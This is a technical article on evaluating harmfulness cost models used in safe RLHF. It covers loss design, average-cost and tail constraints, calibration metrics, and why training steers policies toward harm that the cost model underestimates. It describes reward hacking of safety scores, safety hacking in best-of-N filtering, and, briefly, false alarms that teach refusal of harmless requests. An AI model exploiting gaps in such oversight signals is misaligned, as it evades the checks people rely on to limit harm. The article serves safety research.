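# Testing harmfulness cost models on rare and unfamiliar outputs

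## Harmfulness cost models and the constraint they enforce

A harmfulness cost model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a cost score, a number that rates how harmful the response is. The score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Developers use these scores in safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (safe RLHF), which trains a language model to be more helpful while keeping its average cost score under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023), the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. The limit restrains harm only as far as the scores agree with human judgments, and this agreement matters most on responses that are rare, deliberately provoked or absent from the cost model's training data.

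### Why helpfulness and harm get separate scores

Ordinary RLHF has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys from a statistical point of view. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Second, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model whose scores predict those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible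 response.

A single reward score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when the request itself is harmful. Dai and colleagues use the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, while a detailed plan follows the instruction but is harmful. Annotators who can give only one overall preference must weigh the two themselves, and they do so differently. Asking about each separately raised agreement between annotators modestly, from 61.65% for a single overall preference to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgments, which limits how closely any score can track a single human view of harm.

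Separation also moves the trade-off from the labels to training, where developers can set it. Dai and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed multiple of cost from reward, using seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal by sacrificing the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than a weight that adjusts during training.

### What the annotators label

Crowdworkers first check each prompt and response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, privacy violation, self-harm, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. They label the response safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Each prompt has three to six responses, which gives three to fifteen pairs.

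Seventy annotators, selected from about 200 candidates, did this work. They had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers in a qualifying test. A cost model therefore learns how one trained group interpreted one list of harms.

### The two-part loss

The original cost model is LLaMA-7B, an open language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In each training pair, $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, so the "winner" is the worse of the two. Each response also carries a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if the annotators called it harmful and $-1$ if they called it harmless. Writing $C(y)$ for the cost score, training minimises the average over all pairs of

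$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

The comparison term, on the left, shrinks as the more harmful response scores further above the less harmful one. It does not set the zero point. As Liu and colleagues note, pairwise choices determine only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A limit needs a fixed reference point, and the *Safe RLHF* (2024) conference slides give this as the reason a plain ranking model is not enough.

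The two sign terms set the zero point of the cost scale. For each prompt, a hypothetical response $y_0$ sits exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(C(y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the harmful-or-harmless label already shows which side of the boundary a response is on. The sigmoid of a cost score can therefore be read as the probability that the response is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of +2 about 88%, and a score of −3 about 5%.

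The loss encourages this reading but doesn't guarantee it. The comparison term also affects the scores, and in the second and third rounds of training a small penalty on large scores shrank them toward zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels and push harmless responses above zero, because $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. That count includes each label once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels for every pair, so each label enters $k-1$ times and the ratio of comparison terms to label terms stays the same as $k$ grows. If all $k$ responses are harmless and their scores can move freely, minimizing that loss puts every score below zero. The paper's examples are more convincing than this argument. In one, the safe RLHF cost model gave +0.70 to a reply that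 calls social engineering dangerous and unethical and tells the user not to attempt it.

Some evidence supports keeping both parts. When Dai and colleagues took the cost signal from an ordinary safety classifier, trained only to separate harmful from harmless text, harmlessness improved much less.

### From every response to the average

The goal that Dai and colleagues wrote down first was strict: maximise average reward, subject to $C(y)\le 0$ for every response the policy might give to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce a condition on every possible text. They replaced it with the expected-cost constraint,

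$$\mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0,$$

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's responses, and $d$ is a margin that tightens the limit. The average cost score must stay at or below $-d$. That limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

When the limit applies to the average cost, very low scores can offset high ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their example has two responses, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although a score of +5 means a more than 99% chance of harm. A limit of −3 would rule out that pair, but the pair would pass again if the −10 were −12. The problem also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues started from a policy that met the average limit even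 though nearly half its responses scored above zero, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that is never negative, enforces the constraint. Training maximises average reward minus $\lambda$ times $J_C$, where $J_C$ is the average cost score plus $d$. After rescaling, reward has weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost has weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the two count equally when $\lambda=1$. Between policy updates the multiplier changes by the rule

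$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\exp(\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C),$$

with $\alpha$ a step size. The third round used $\alpha=0.04$, a starting $\lambda$ of 1 and a limit of −3. If the measured average cost is −1, then $J_C=2$ and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. If the average is −5, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.92. Such steps compound over many updates. While the policy exceeds the limit, cost counts for more and more; once it is comfortably inside, cost fades and training goes back to pursuing reward. The constraint is binding when it is changing what the policy learns, because the policy would exceed the limit without it.

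No human label enters this loop. The training program estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of the cost model's own outputs.

### What later work kept

The 2023 system is the origin of the method and long out of date as a system: its policy started as Alpaca-7B, a small model by any current standard. Its formulation has lasted. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes the average-cost constraint as one that many works have tackled, some with several costs or separate categories of unsafe content. Others alter the constraint or the way they impose it:

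- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of cost scores, relative to a reference policy, instead of the average.
- Pandit and colleagues score responses with a classifier trained on absolute labels and apply a fixed penalty when the average exceeds the limit.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights alone and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it generates text.

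*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces high-confidence safe RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, and the finished policy must then pass a test based on an upper confidence bound on its average cost over held-out prompts. The guarantee accounts for sampling error in the prompts and responses but not for errors in the cost model, because the same cost model scores the test. This version also drops the sign terms from the cost model's loss and keeps only the comparisons, which do not determine where zero falls on the cost scale.

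Researchers also reuse the original scores directly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal from the unified cost model that the Peking University group released. Dai and colleagues trained that model on data balanced across all three rounds. They built it to evaluate policies quickly and did not train their own policies on it.

### Calibration and ranking accuracy

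A cost model can rank responses correctly by harmfulness and still give them scores that are too high or too low. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the more harmful response gets the higher score. Calibration measures how closely the predicted probabilities of harm match the observed frequency of harm. If a calibrated model gives each response in a large set a 20% chance of harm, people will label about one in five of them harmful.

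This example uses four responses, two of which people call harmful, and three invented cost models. The bracketed numbers are the probabilities of harm that the scores imply.

| Response | Human label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | +2 (0.88) | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) |
| 2 | harmful | +1 (0.73) | −2 (0.12) | 0 (0.50) |
| 3 | harmless | −1 (0.27) | −4 (0.02) | 0 (0.50) |
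| 4 | harmless | −2 (0.12) | −5 (0.01) | 0 (0.50) |
| Average | half harmful | 0 (0.50) | −3 (0.10) | 0 (0.50) |

Model B's scores are model A's minus 3. Both models score every harmful response above every harmless one, so no test of ranking can distinguish them. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Yet model B classifies all four responses as harmless and predicts a harm rate of one tenth when the true rate is one half. Its average score of −3 would also satisfy the limit that Dai and colleagues set in their later rounds.

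Model C has the opposite fault. Its 50% matches the observed frequency, and it cannot tell any response from any other. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point formally: a perfectly calibrated predictor can be useless for classification, and an accurate one can be badly calibrated. (Four responses can illustrate calibration but are far too few to measure it.)

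The order of the scores is mainly what matters for a reward model, but for a cost model their level matters too, because the multiplier's update compares the average score with a fixed threshold. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of control tasks rather than language models, that even a small error in the estimated cost can move the multiplier in the wrong direction if it pushes the estimate across the threshold.

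### Base rates and unfamiliar responses

The base rate is the share of responses under study that are harmful, and successful training lowers it. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful. That share fell to 2.45% after three rounds of safe RLHF. A cost model that labeled every response harmless would be right on more than 97% of the responses from the final round.

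Training also changes what the responses look like. Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of prompts or responses between the cost model's training and its use, and an out-of-distribution output is a response unlike those in the cost model's training data. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, one early policy declined to answer, discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard such half-refusals as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. In each round, they collected new labels for the newest policy's responses and retrained the cost model on them, but its accuracy at telling harmful responses from harmless ones was lower in both later rounds than in the first.

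### Why training seeks out underestimated harm

If the cost model's mistakes fell at random on the policy's responses, high and low errors might roughly cancel in the average. Training works against that. Write the cost score as the true cost plus an error, $C = C^{*} + e$. The policy then moves toward responses with a high value of

$$R - \lambda C^{*} - \lambda e,$$

where $R$ is the reward score. A negative error, an underestimate of harm, improves this total exactly as much as a real reduction in harm of the same size. Suppose 100 candidate responses all have a true cost of +1, and the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 100 scores will average about −1.5. The cost model is unbiased across the 100 responses, and the one it rates safest still looks clearly harmless.

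Studies of control tasks have measured this bias. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared estimated costs with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimates under two standard algorithms in several environments. Wu and colleagues found the same bias with another algorithm, along with frequent constraint violations. Part of the bias in these tasks arises because estimates feed into later estimates over a long series of actions. That part is less applicable to safe RLHF, where the cost model stays fixed during a round and scores only complete responses, but training still selects for low scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this selection. Crowdworkers confirmed that harmful responses fell, which shows that this selection need not defeat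 the method on ordinary evaluation prompts.

Two features of safe RLHF strengthen the incentive to exploit underestimates. First, the harmful answer to a harmful request often has the higher reward, as with the serial-killer prompt, so underestimating its cost removes the only penalty against it. Second, the constraint applies to the average cost, so a harmful response with a true cost of +5 and a score of −10 also makes room under the limit for other responses with high scores. Widespread underestimates also lower the measured average, which lowers $\lambda$ and weakens the overall pressure to avoid harm.

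Average accuracy gives little protection. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows why in a simpler setting, where a separate safety classifier filters finished responses and plays no part in training. The system draws $N$ responses, discards those the classifier rejects and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. In the paper's toy simulation, 1% of candidates are harmful responses that pass the filter, and reward errors are larger for these than for the safe ones. With the filter unchanged, the share of returned answers that are harmful rises from 2.3% at $N=1$ to 99.96% at $N=8192$.

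The effect was much smaller with real language models. On 714 adversarial prompts, when the reward model from the original safe RLHF work ranked the responses, the share rose from 9.1% at $N=1$ to 13.4% at $N=256$, as judged by another classifier rather than by people. When Wachi and colleagues changed only the reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. The damage from a given set of missed harms therefore depends partly on which responses the reward model scores highly, and testing the safety scores alone will not reveal this.

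## Choosing error measures that matter at the constraint

To test a cost model, researchers collect responses, ask people which ones are harmful, and compare those labels with the model's scores. They can summarise the comparison with many error measures, and two measures can rank the same cost models in opposite orders. The useful measure depends on the constraint, because different mistakes affect a limit on the average cost than affect a limit on the worst responses.

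### The basic formulas

Take $N$ responses. Response $i$ has a cost score $C_i$, an implied probability of harm $p_i=\sigma(C_i)$, and a human label $y_i$, which is 1 if people call the response harmful and 0 if they don't. A score above zero counts as a prediction of harm. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it scores as harmful:

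$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\,y_i=1,\ C_i\le 0\}}{\#\{i:\,y_i=1\}},\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\,y_i=0,\ C_i>0\}}{\#\{i:\,y_i=0\}}.$$

Both rates ignore how far a score lies from zero, so a harmful response scored −0.1 counts the same as one scored −10. Neither depends on the base rate of harmful responses, unlike the false omission rate, which *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses for thresholded scores. The false omission rate is the share of harmful responses among those the model passes as harmless. If training halves the base rate, the false omission rate roughly halves too, even though the cost model has become no better at recognising harm.

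The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability.

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts from the model's confidence, which is $p_i$ when the model predicts harm and $1-p_i$ when it predicts no harm. The tester sorts responses into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

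$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to separate safety classifiers and found average errors above 10% even for the best.

The signed error in average cost keeps the direction of the mistakes:

$$b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(C_i-C_i^{*}),$$

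where $C_i^{*}$ is a reference cost based on human judgment. A negative $b$ means that the cost model underestimates harm on average.

### How a low ECE can hide missed harm

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful. A cost model gives 60 of these a 0.99 probability of harm. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.01, the same as every harmless output. Its confidence in the class it predicts is therefore 0.99 for every output, and its accuracy is 99,960 out of 100,000, or 0.9996. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference, 0.0096, or about 1%, although the model misses 40% of the harmful outputs.

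Varying the number of misses makes ECE look even worse. The first three models below use only the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the fourth gives every output the base rate of 0.001.

| Cost model | Miss rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 harmful outputs | 0% | 1.00% | 0.00010 |
| Finds 60 | 40% | 0.96% | 0.00049 |
| Finds none | 100% | 0.90% | 0.00108 |
| Gives every output 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0.00100 |

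ECE ranks the perfect detector last because a 1% probability of harm is too high for the harmless outputs, and every missed harm brings the observed frequency a little closer to 1%. The flat prediction in the fourth row is perfectly calibrated but useless, like model C in the earlier example. The Brier score ranks the perfect detector first. Its values all look tiny, but a model that always predicts the base rate scores only 0.00100, as the fourth row shows. Finding 60 of the 100 harmful outputs cuts that score by about half.

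Biswas (2026) states the limit as a proposition in *Confidently Wrong*: $m$ confident misses contribute at most $m/N$ to ECE computed over all responses. In the example, $m/N$ is 0.04 percentage points, exactly the difference between the first two rows. The contribution goes to zero as harmful outputs become rarer.

Some recent measures give confident mistakes more weight, and they can have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an "overconfident error rate" for guard models, the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. For the 60-of-100 detector that share is 0.04%. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the calibrated size ratio,

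$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}_i},$$

which equals 1 under perfect calibration and exceeds 1 when a model makes more errors than its confidence allows. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large while ECE stays below $1/N$. But for the 60-of-100 detector it comes to only 0.04, because 99% confidence allows for 1,000 errors and the model made 40. By this measure the detector is far too cautious. If the two probabilities were 0.9999 and 0.0001 instead, the ratio would be 4 and the ECE 0.03%, with the same 40 misses. The ratio catches unjustified certainty and can pass a cost model that fails to recognise a large share of rare harm. Computing it on the 100 harmful outputs alone gives 40, so the choice of responses matters more here than the choice of formula.

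### Confidence on the harmful responses alone

Biswas's severity-aware measures take this step. He designed them for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads. These detectors are separate safety classifiers, but the formulas carry over to cost models with "harmful response" in place of "attack". Severity is the average confidence with which the model calls its missed cases harmless:

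$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i),$$

where $M$ is the set of misses. A second measure averages $1-p_i$ over all $N^{+}$ harmful responses, and a third averages the square:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-p_i),\qquad \text{Brier}_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-p_i)^2.$$

Biswas writes the second measure with bins, but every label in it is 1, so the bins cancel out. For the detector that finds 60 of 100, the three values are 0.99, 0.402 and 0.392. Adding more harmless responses does not change these values.

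In Biswas's clearest case, one detector had an ECE of 0.062 on a mix of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, and 0.907 on the attacks alone. It still caught 78% of those attacks, because he had set its alarm threshold at a probability of 0.004. A system that only raises alarms can still work with badly scaled probabilities if its threshold is set to suit them. A cost model in safe RLHF is less tolerant of bad scaling, because training uses the scores themselves.

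The threshold limits how low severity can fall, because a miss has to score below it. In Biswas's tests of three released detectors, the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity could not have fallen below about 0.97. He presents as his central finding that severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 under every kind of attack where he could estimate it. With a cost model's threshold at a score of zero, or a probability of 0.5, severity can range from 0.5 to 1 and is much more informative.

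The name $\text{ECE}_{\text{harm}}$ is also misleading. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.5 to a set of borderline responses, half of them are harmful, and the measure records an error of 0.5 on that half. A model that gives 1 to every response gets an error of zero. $\text{ECE}_{\text{harm}}$ measures how strongly the cost model recognises known harm, so it should be reported with the false alarm rate.

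A scoring rule can also treat underestimates as worse than overestimates without discarding the harmless responses. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses for this purpose. If $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate, the loss is

$$B(q\,|\,p)=\int_{q}^{p}(t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The factor $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ is largest near zero, so a larger $\alpha$ penalises underestimates more heavily, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. For example, if the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are both wrong by a factor of ten. Squared error ($\alpha=0$) penalises the high estimate 100 times as much as the low one. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the loss for the low estimate is almost five times the loss for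 the high one.

Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating how often small transformers produce a particular rare token. This task is far from judging harm, but their results show that the choice of penalty can change which method performs best. Their own method often did better under symmetric penalties, while a rival that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. A tester of cost models could apply the same loss to harm rates for groups of responses, such as those within a narrow band of scores, because human labels can establish $q$ for a group, whereas $q$ is usually unknown for a single response.

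### Errors in the average

The expected-cost constraint uses the mean score, so the cost model's average signed error shifts the effective limit by the same amount. If the measured average must stay at or below −3 and the cost model underestimates by 2 on average, the true average can be as high as −1.

Harmful-or-harmless labels are not enough to measure $b$, because they have no position on the cost scale. The simplest substitute is the predicted harm rate minus the observed one, or the mean of $p_i$ minus the mean of $y_i$. Testers who need cost units can ask several people about each response and convert the share $h$ who call it harmful into $\ln(h/(1-h))$. If nine out of ten do, the reference cost is about +2.2. Unanimous answers give infinite values, so the method needs some smoothing. It also measures how much people agree more than how serious the harm is.

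The other option is a severity scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents' actions under attack by severity level and reports the signed bias of three language-model judges against a programmed reference. The judges shared a blind spot at level 6, where a later step escalates an earlier harmful action. A tester who looked only at the average bias would have missed this and called the judges cautious, because they rated severity slightly too high on average.

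The same thing happens with cost scores. Suppose a policy gives 9,900 responses with a cost of −8 and 100 harmful ones with a cost of +6, so the true mean is −7.86. Suppose also that the cost model wrongly scores the harmful ones at −2.

| | Correct scores | Harmful responses scored −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 10,000 | −7.86 | −7.94 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | +6 | −2 |
| Mean of scores above zero, counting the rest as 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

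The cost model has missed every harmful response, yet its signed error over all responses is only −0.08. These misses also barely change the multiplier $\lambda$. With the step size and limit from Dai and colleagues' third round, one update takes $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.823 with the correct scores and to 0.821 with the wrong ones. Reporting the signed error separately for harmful and harmless responses makes the failure visible in the report, because the error is −8 for the first group and 0 for the second.

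The last row of the table uses the alternative constraint that Peng and colleagues propose, which replaces $C$ with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging so that very low scores can no longer offset high ones. With correct scores, the method detects the 100 harmful responses and keeps training against them. With the wrong scores, it detects none of them, and its training rule makes the miss worse. The algorithm divides each batch at a score of zero and updates the policy on the lower group using reward alone. A harmful response scored −2 therefore gets no cost penalty, and training makes it more likely if its reward is high. Under the ordinary average-cost method, the same response would still be at a disadvantage against a refusal scored −8, as long as $\lambda$ is above zero. A developer who adopts the stricter constraint therefore depends more on a low miss rate at zero.

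### Constraints on the worst responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the form used for costs:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1}Q(q)\,dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the quantile function, the score that a fraction $q$ of responses do not exceed. The "mean of the worst 1%" in the example is CVaR with $\varepsilon=0.01$. Work on language models often applies the idea to rewards, where the bad tail is the low one. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, for example.

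Evidence from control tasks suggests that policies sometimes, though not usually, meet a cost limit on average but exceed it in the tail. *BCPPO* (2026) reports 175 training runs, 18 of which ended with a policy whose mean cost met the limit but whose CVaR exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task showed no such pattern.

A CVaR limit is also harder to estimate, because the worst 1% of a batch of 256 responses is only two or three responses. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that CVaR estimates become unstable when violations are rare, as they are after successful safety training.

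Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by giving every quantile a weight:

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 Q(q)\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where $w$ is never negative, never decreases as $q$ rises, and integrates to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Putting all the weight on the top 10% gives CVaR for the worst tenth. A smoothly rising $w$ takes account of every response and emphasises the costly ones.

Chittepu and colleagues build their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), on these weights. Dominance here means that one policy's cost is no higher than another's at every quantile. RAD compares the policy in training, $\theta$, with a fixed reference policy and requires

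$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\theta}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The integral adds up the quantiles at which the new policy has lower costs than the reference. At each step, the method samples responses from the policy, scores them and computes the quantiles. It then works out how each quantile should change using a smoothed form of optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another.

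Although the aim is to control the whole distribution, this inequality doesn't require dominance, because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a policy could lower its costs by 12 across the bottom 90% of quantiles, raise them by 20 in the top 10%, and still pass with a score of 10.8. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee includes a correction term that measures the deteriorations, and they expect this term to approach zero as training converges. Weighting the tail more heavily reduces this problem, since improvements among already harmless responses then count for little.

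The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences on helpfulness and harm. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa=10$ and gave ordinary safe RLHF a limit of −10. These settings are comparable because the reference policy's average cost was close to zero. On BeaverTails test prompts, 97% of the CVaR version's responses were rated safe, compared with 93% for safe RLHF. The same cost model supplied the training signal and scored the test responses, so any harm it underrated in training would also have passed as safe in the test.

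The results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, are better evidence. For these prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, compared pairs of responses and chose the less harmful one. The table gives RAD's results against safe RLHF as means and standard deviations, in percent, over three training runs.

| RAD weighting | $w(q)$ | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
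| Uniform | 1 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 ± 15.0 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| Single quantile | narrow peak at 0.9 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 28.6 ± 16.8 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 10 above 0.9, otherwise 0 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 ± 2.1 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
| Linear | $2q$ | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 12.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| Wang | a rising curve from insurance pricing | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 7.4 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
| Exponential | $3e^{3q}/(e^{3}-1)$ | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 ± 7.0 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |
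| Power | $3q^2$ | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |

Only the exponential and power versions have leads that look large compared with the variation between runs. CVaR's 3.7-point lead is well within that variation, and the uniform version, the closest to an ordinary average, has no advantage. This pattern fits the claim that emphasising the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts, but three runs of one small model are weak evidence for it. Pairwise choices also don't show how many responses were harmful in absolute terms, and no people judged the responses.

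### When the tail scores are themselves wrong

A tail-weighted constraint identifies the worst responses by their scores. In the example with 10,000 responses, correct scores give a CVaR of +6, which exceeds a limit of zero, while the wrong scores give −2, which satisfies it. The CVaR of −2 would still exceed a limit of −3, because the harmful responses still have the highest scores even though those scores are too low. If the cost model had scored them at −9, harmless responses would have replaced them in the worst 1%, and the CVaR would have been −8.

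So with a strict enough limit, tail weighting can tolerate errors in the cost model's absolute scores, as long as the model still ranks harmful responses near the top. Tail weighting can't help when the model ranks harmful responses among the safest.

CVaR does prevent a spuriously low score from making room for high ones, because it ignores everything outside the tail. This matters most if the errors are sometimes extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reward scores in which very large values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. It shows that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can fail to stop a policy from exploiting such scores, since a small probability of an extreme score can shift the average a lot with little drift. The analysis concerns rewards, but extremely low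 cost scores would let a policy exploit an average-cost limit in the same way.

The drawback is greater sensitivity to errors inside the tail. An error of size $\delta$ on the worst 1% of responses moves the overall mean by $0.01\,\delta$ and the CVaR by $\delta$. If the cost model wrongly scores 100 harmless medical answers at +6, an average-cost limit puts little pressure on the policy to stop giving them, but a CVaR limit puts strong pressure on it. Chittepu and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the cost model, so their results don't show how much tail error RAD can tolerate. To test this directly, researchers could corrupt the scores of known harmful responses by increasing amounts, train under both kinds of constraint, and have people judge the results.

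### Why comparisons leave zero undefined

All the measures that use a threshold or an average assume that zero means the same thing for every prompt. Comparisons alone leave the zero point open, and it can even differ from prompt to prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, and add a constant $k(x)$ to the score of every response to it. The comparison term of the loss does not change:

$$\big[C(x,y_w)+k(x)\big]-\big[C(x,y_l)+k(x)\big]=C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l).$$

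*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general proposition about preference models. Only the sign terms in the loss remove this freedom.

The effect of an arbitrary $k(x)$ depends on the constraint. A fixed limit on the average shifts by the mean of $k$ over all prompts. When a constraint compares the average costs of two policies on the same prompts, $k$ cancels. It does not cancel in quantiles over many prompts. Suppose a policy's answer to prompt A has a true cost of +4 and its answer to prompt B has −4. Adding 10 to every score for prompt B fits the comparisons equally well, but it raises the harmless answer to +6 and puts it at the top of the tail, so a CVaR constraint would act on the wrong prompt.

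This matters for RAD because Chittepu and colleagues say they trained the cost model with the standard pairwise loss, but also say they followed the original safe RLHF procedure, which includes the sign terms. If they used only comparisons, their shares of "safe" responses depend on a zero point that the data did not fix. The HarmBench comparisons avoid this problem because the judge did not use cost scores. The same doubt applies to the statistical test in high-confidence safe RLHF.

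A tester can check for this problem by collecting absolute labels for several responses to each of many prompts. If the cost model's score at which people start calling responses harmful varies widely between prompts, a single threshold will not work, no matter how well the model ranks responses within each prompt.

### Matching the measure to the constraint

The quantity that training compares with its limit determines which error to look at first.

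| Constraint | Quantity training uses | Most relevant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Mean score | Signed error in average cost, split by human label |
| Every response at or below zero | Scores above zero | Miss rate and false alarm rate at zero |
| CVaR or another tail weighting | Highest scores | Share of harmful responses that fall outside the tail, and signed error inside it |
| Improvement on a reference policy | Gap between two policies' scores | Difference between the signed errors on the two policies' responses |
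| Average probability of harm | Mean of $p_i$ | Predicted minus observed harm rate, with ECE and the Brier score as checks on individual predictions |

The fourth row covers RAD, where testers can easily overlook the difference between the cost model's error on the new policy's responses and its error on the reference policy's. If the model underestimates the cost of the new policy's responses by 3 points more than it does for the reference policy's, then 3 of the required 10 points of improvement are not real. A test on the reference policy's responses alone cannot detect this.

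When misses and false alarms both matter, evaluators have to decide how much weight to give each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which evaluates monitors for a deployed model, counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. That is reasonable for a filter on live traffic: if 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 999 false alarms, against at most 100 correct ones. Misses deserve more weight for a cost model used in training, because training pushes the policy toward harmful outputs that the cost model misses. False alarms train the policy to refuse harmless requests, which is a real loss, but one that users will notice.

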